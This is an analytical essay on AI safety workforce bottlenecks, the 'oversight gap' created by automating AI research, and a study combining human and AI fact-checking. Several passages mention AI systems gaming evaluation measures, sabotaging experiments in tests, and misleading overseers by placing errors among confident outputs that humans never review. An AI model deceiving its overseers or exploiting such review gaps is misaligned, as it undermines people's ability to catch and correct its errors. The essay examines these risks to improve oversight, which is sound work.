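In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who mostly described a shortage of senior people who could supervise juniors. A free tutor would do less to fix that than it would to fix a shortage of knowledge. Even a well-funded organisation can add only as many beginners as its senior staff have time to guide, so it hires people who need little guidance and finds them mainly through recommendations from trusted colleagues. Interviewees thought three months of a fellowship was often too short to tell whether someone could work independently.

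MATS trains juniors under mentors, so it may be inclined to see mentoring as the bottleneck. But it accepted only 27% of the people who offered to mentor in winter 2026, so either most of them were not good enough or MATS lacked money and places rather than volunteers. The report also summarizes impressions, and few of the interviews concerned governance.

The interviewees described knowledge that people can't get by studying. At the leading AI companies, one team may discover a way to reduce harmful output, and another has to build it into a product without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. People outside these companies can't study the second team's work because the systems are private. The equivalent in governance is knowing how an agency actually reaches a decision, which people mostly learn by working in one.

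The effect of pay is harder to judge. It doesn't seem to be keeping beginners away, since there are seventeen applicants for every place. It may matter a good deal for senior people, whom AI developers also want to hire, but interviewees said little about it. On this evidence, mentors are scarcest, followed by access to real systems, and basic knowledge is much less scarce than either.

Automation seems to be making the first shortage worse. Interviewees said experienced engineers notice when AI has designed a program badly and tell it what to change, while juniors often accept the code and build on it until someone has to rewrite it. The interviewees expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years, but future mentors can only come from today's juniors.

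An AI tutor could help modestly here. Mentors spend some of their time explaining methods and reading drafts, and a good tutor can do much of that. If this let each of 100 mentors take two fellows instead of one, the programme would nearly double in size. Mentors would still have to judge which research questions are worth asking and vouch for their fellows afterwards.

Authority is also scarce. Rohin Shah, who works on safety at Google DeepMind, told Robert Wiblin that his team's bottleneck had moved from working out the ideal approach to getting obviously useful measures adopted "inside a complicated organisation". In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust. The Associated Press reports that they accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, which the company denies. Whoever is right, three skilled people can no longer work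 on safety inside the company. Gaube and colleagues warn of oversight arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it, a problem that training can't correct.

### The oversight gap

The number of overseers needed depends on how much there is to oversee. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) examines this for AI development, which companies are increasingly handing to AI systems. It defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight needed and the oversight achieved. Capacity, which covers the expertise, working hours and tools available, limits how much oversight a company can achieve, but a company with plenty of experts can still skip a review to save time.

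Automation can increase the need for oversight while reducing people's ability to provide it. AI systems work faster than people and produce more code, experiments and decisions to review. They may also make more mistakes, or game the measures that people use to judge them. If progress speeds up, each decision matters more, because the next model may be a bigger advance than the last. Meanwhile, companies may employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may lose the detailed understanding they gained from writing the code themselves.

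An invented example shows how the gap can grow even as people review more. Fifty researchers make 500 changes a week to the code that trains a company's models. Each change takes two hours to review properly, so the researchers can cover the 1,000 hours needed if each spends 20 hours a week on review. Then AI agents take over the writing and produce 2,000 changes a week. The researchers now review full time, for a total of 2,000 hours a week, but the changes need 4,000. A tool that could safely clear half the changes would close the gap. If the researchers' knowledge of the code then faded, so that each review took three hours, they would again be short by 1,000 hours a week.

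Chan and colleagues also list ways automation could narrow the gap. AI agents leave detailed logs, and a company can watch everything they do, which no human employee would tolerate. Researchers who no longer write code have more time for checking, although their employer may prefer them to spend it building a stronger model. Better AI systems might also make fewer mistakes than people. They compare this with the move from assembly language to modern programming languages, which let programmers write far more complex software without reading the machine's instructions, and the software still does roughly what they intended.

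Nobody yet knows which effects are larger. The paper does not measure the gap, but it proposes 14 measurements that companies and others could start to collect. One is the share of AI-produced work later found to be defective, broken down by how closely people had reviewed it. This would track the gap directly but takes the most effort. Another is how often a company's checks catch an AI system that has been instructed to sabotage experiments in a test environment. Easier measurements include how researchers spend their hours and which actions AI systems may take without human approval. Companies hold most of this information, so outside auditors would need access to it and the skill to interpret it.

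### If AI does most of the checking

The best argument against training large numbers of overseers is that AI will do most of the checking better than people can. Human reviewers miss errors and defer to machines, as the Greek teachers and the lay judges of melanoma did. Software doesn't tire, and a company can run a thousand copies overnight. On this view, the world needs only a handful of people to decide what the AI should check for, and it probably has them already.

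*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested how much people still add to AI fact-checking. The researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind, built an AI system to check the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences that the company's Gemini models had written in answer to users. The system searched the web, judged each sentence 50 times and took the most common verdict. The researchers measured its confidence by the share of runs that agreed with that verdict. They also paid 475 people, recruited online and not chosen for skill at fact-checking, to judge the same sentences.

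The AI was right 87.7% of the time, the average person 75.1%, and the majority verdict of several people 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Giving those sentences to people and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Also showing the people the search results and quotations the AI had found raised it to 91.3%, with 29% fewer mistakes than the AI made alone.

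When the AI showed raters its verdict, reasoning and confidence along with the evidence, they relied on it too much. Showing only the evidence helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. But as the raters got better with practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and the more leading kinds of assistance made them worse. A company would therefore have to keep testing its reviewers and changing the help it gives them.

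The result partly supports the objectors, since people had to look at only about 15% of the sentences, and ordinary online workers were good enough. A stronger AI could shrink that share or do better than people on all of it. But a smaller share of the work does not always require fewer people. If AI systems produced ten times as many sentences, 15% of them would be more than the original total. Hard cases may also require more than a web search when the task is to check a training run or a treatment plan.

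The arrangement has another weakness. In the study, the AI was wrong on about 125 of the 1,638 sentences about which it was confident. These errors made up around three quarters of the mistakes that remained in the best combined system, and under its rules no person would ever look at them. An AI that had learned to mislead its overseers would also put its errors among these unreviewed sentences. Jain and colleagues could count the errors only because careful human raters had already judged every sentence.
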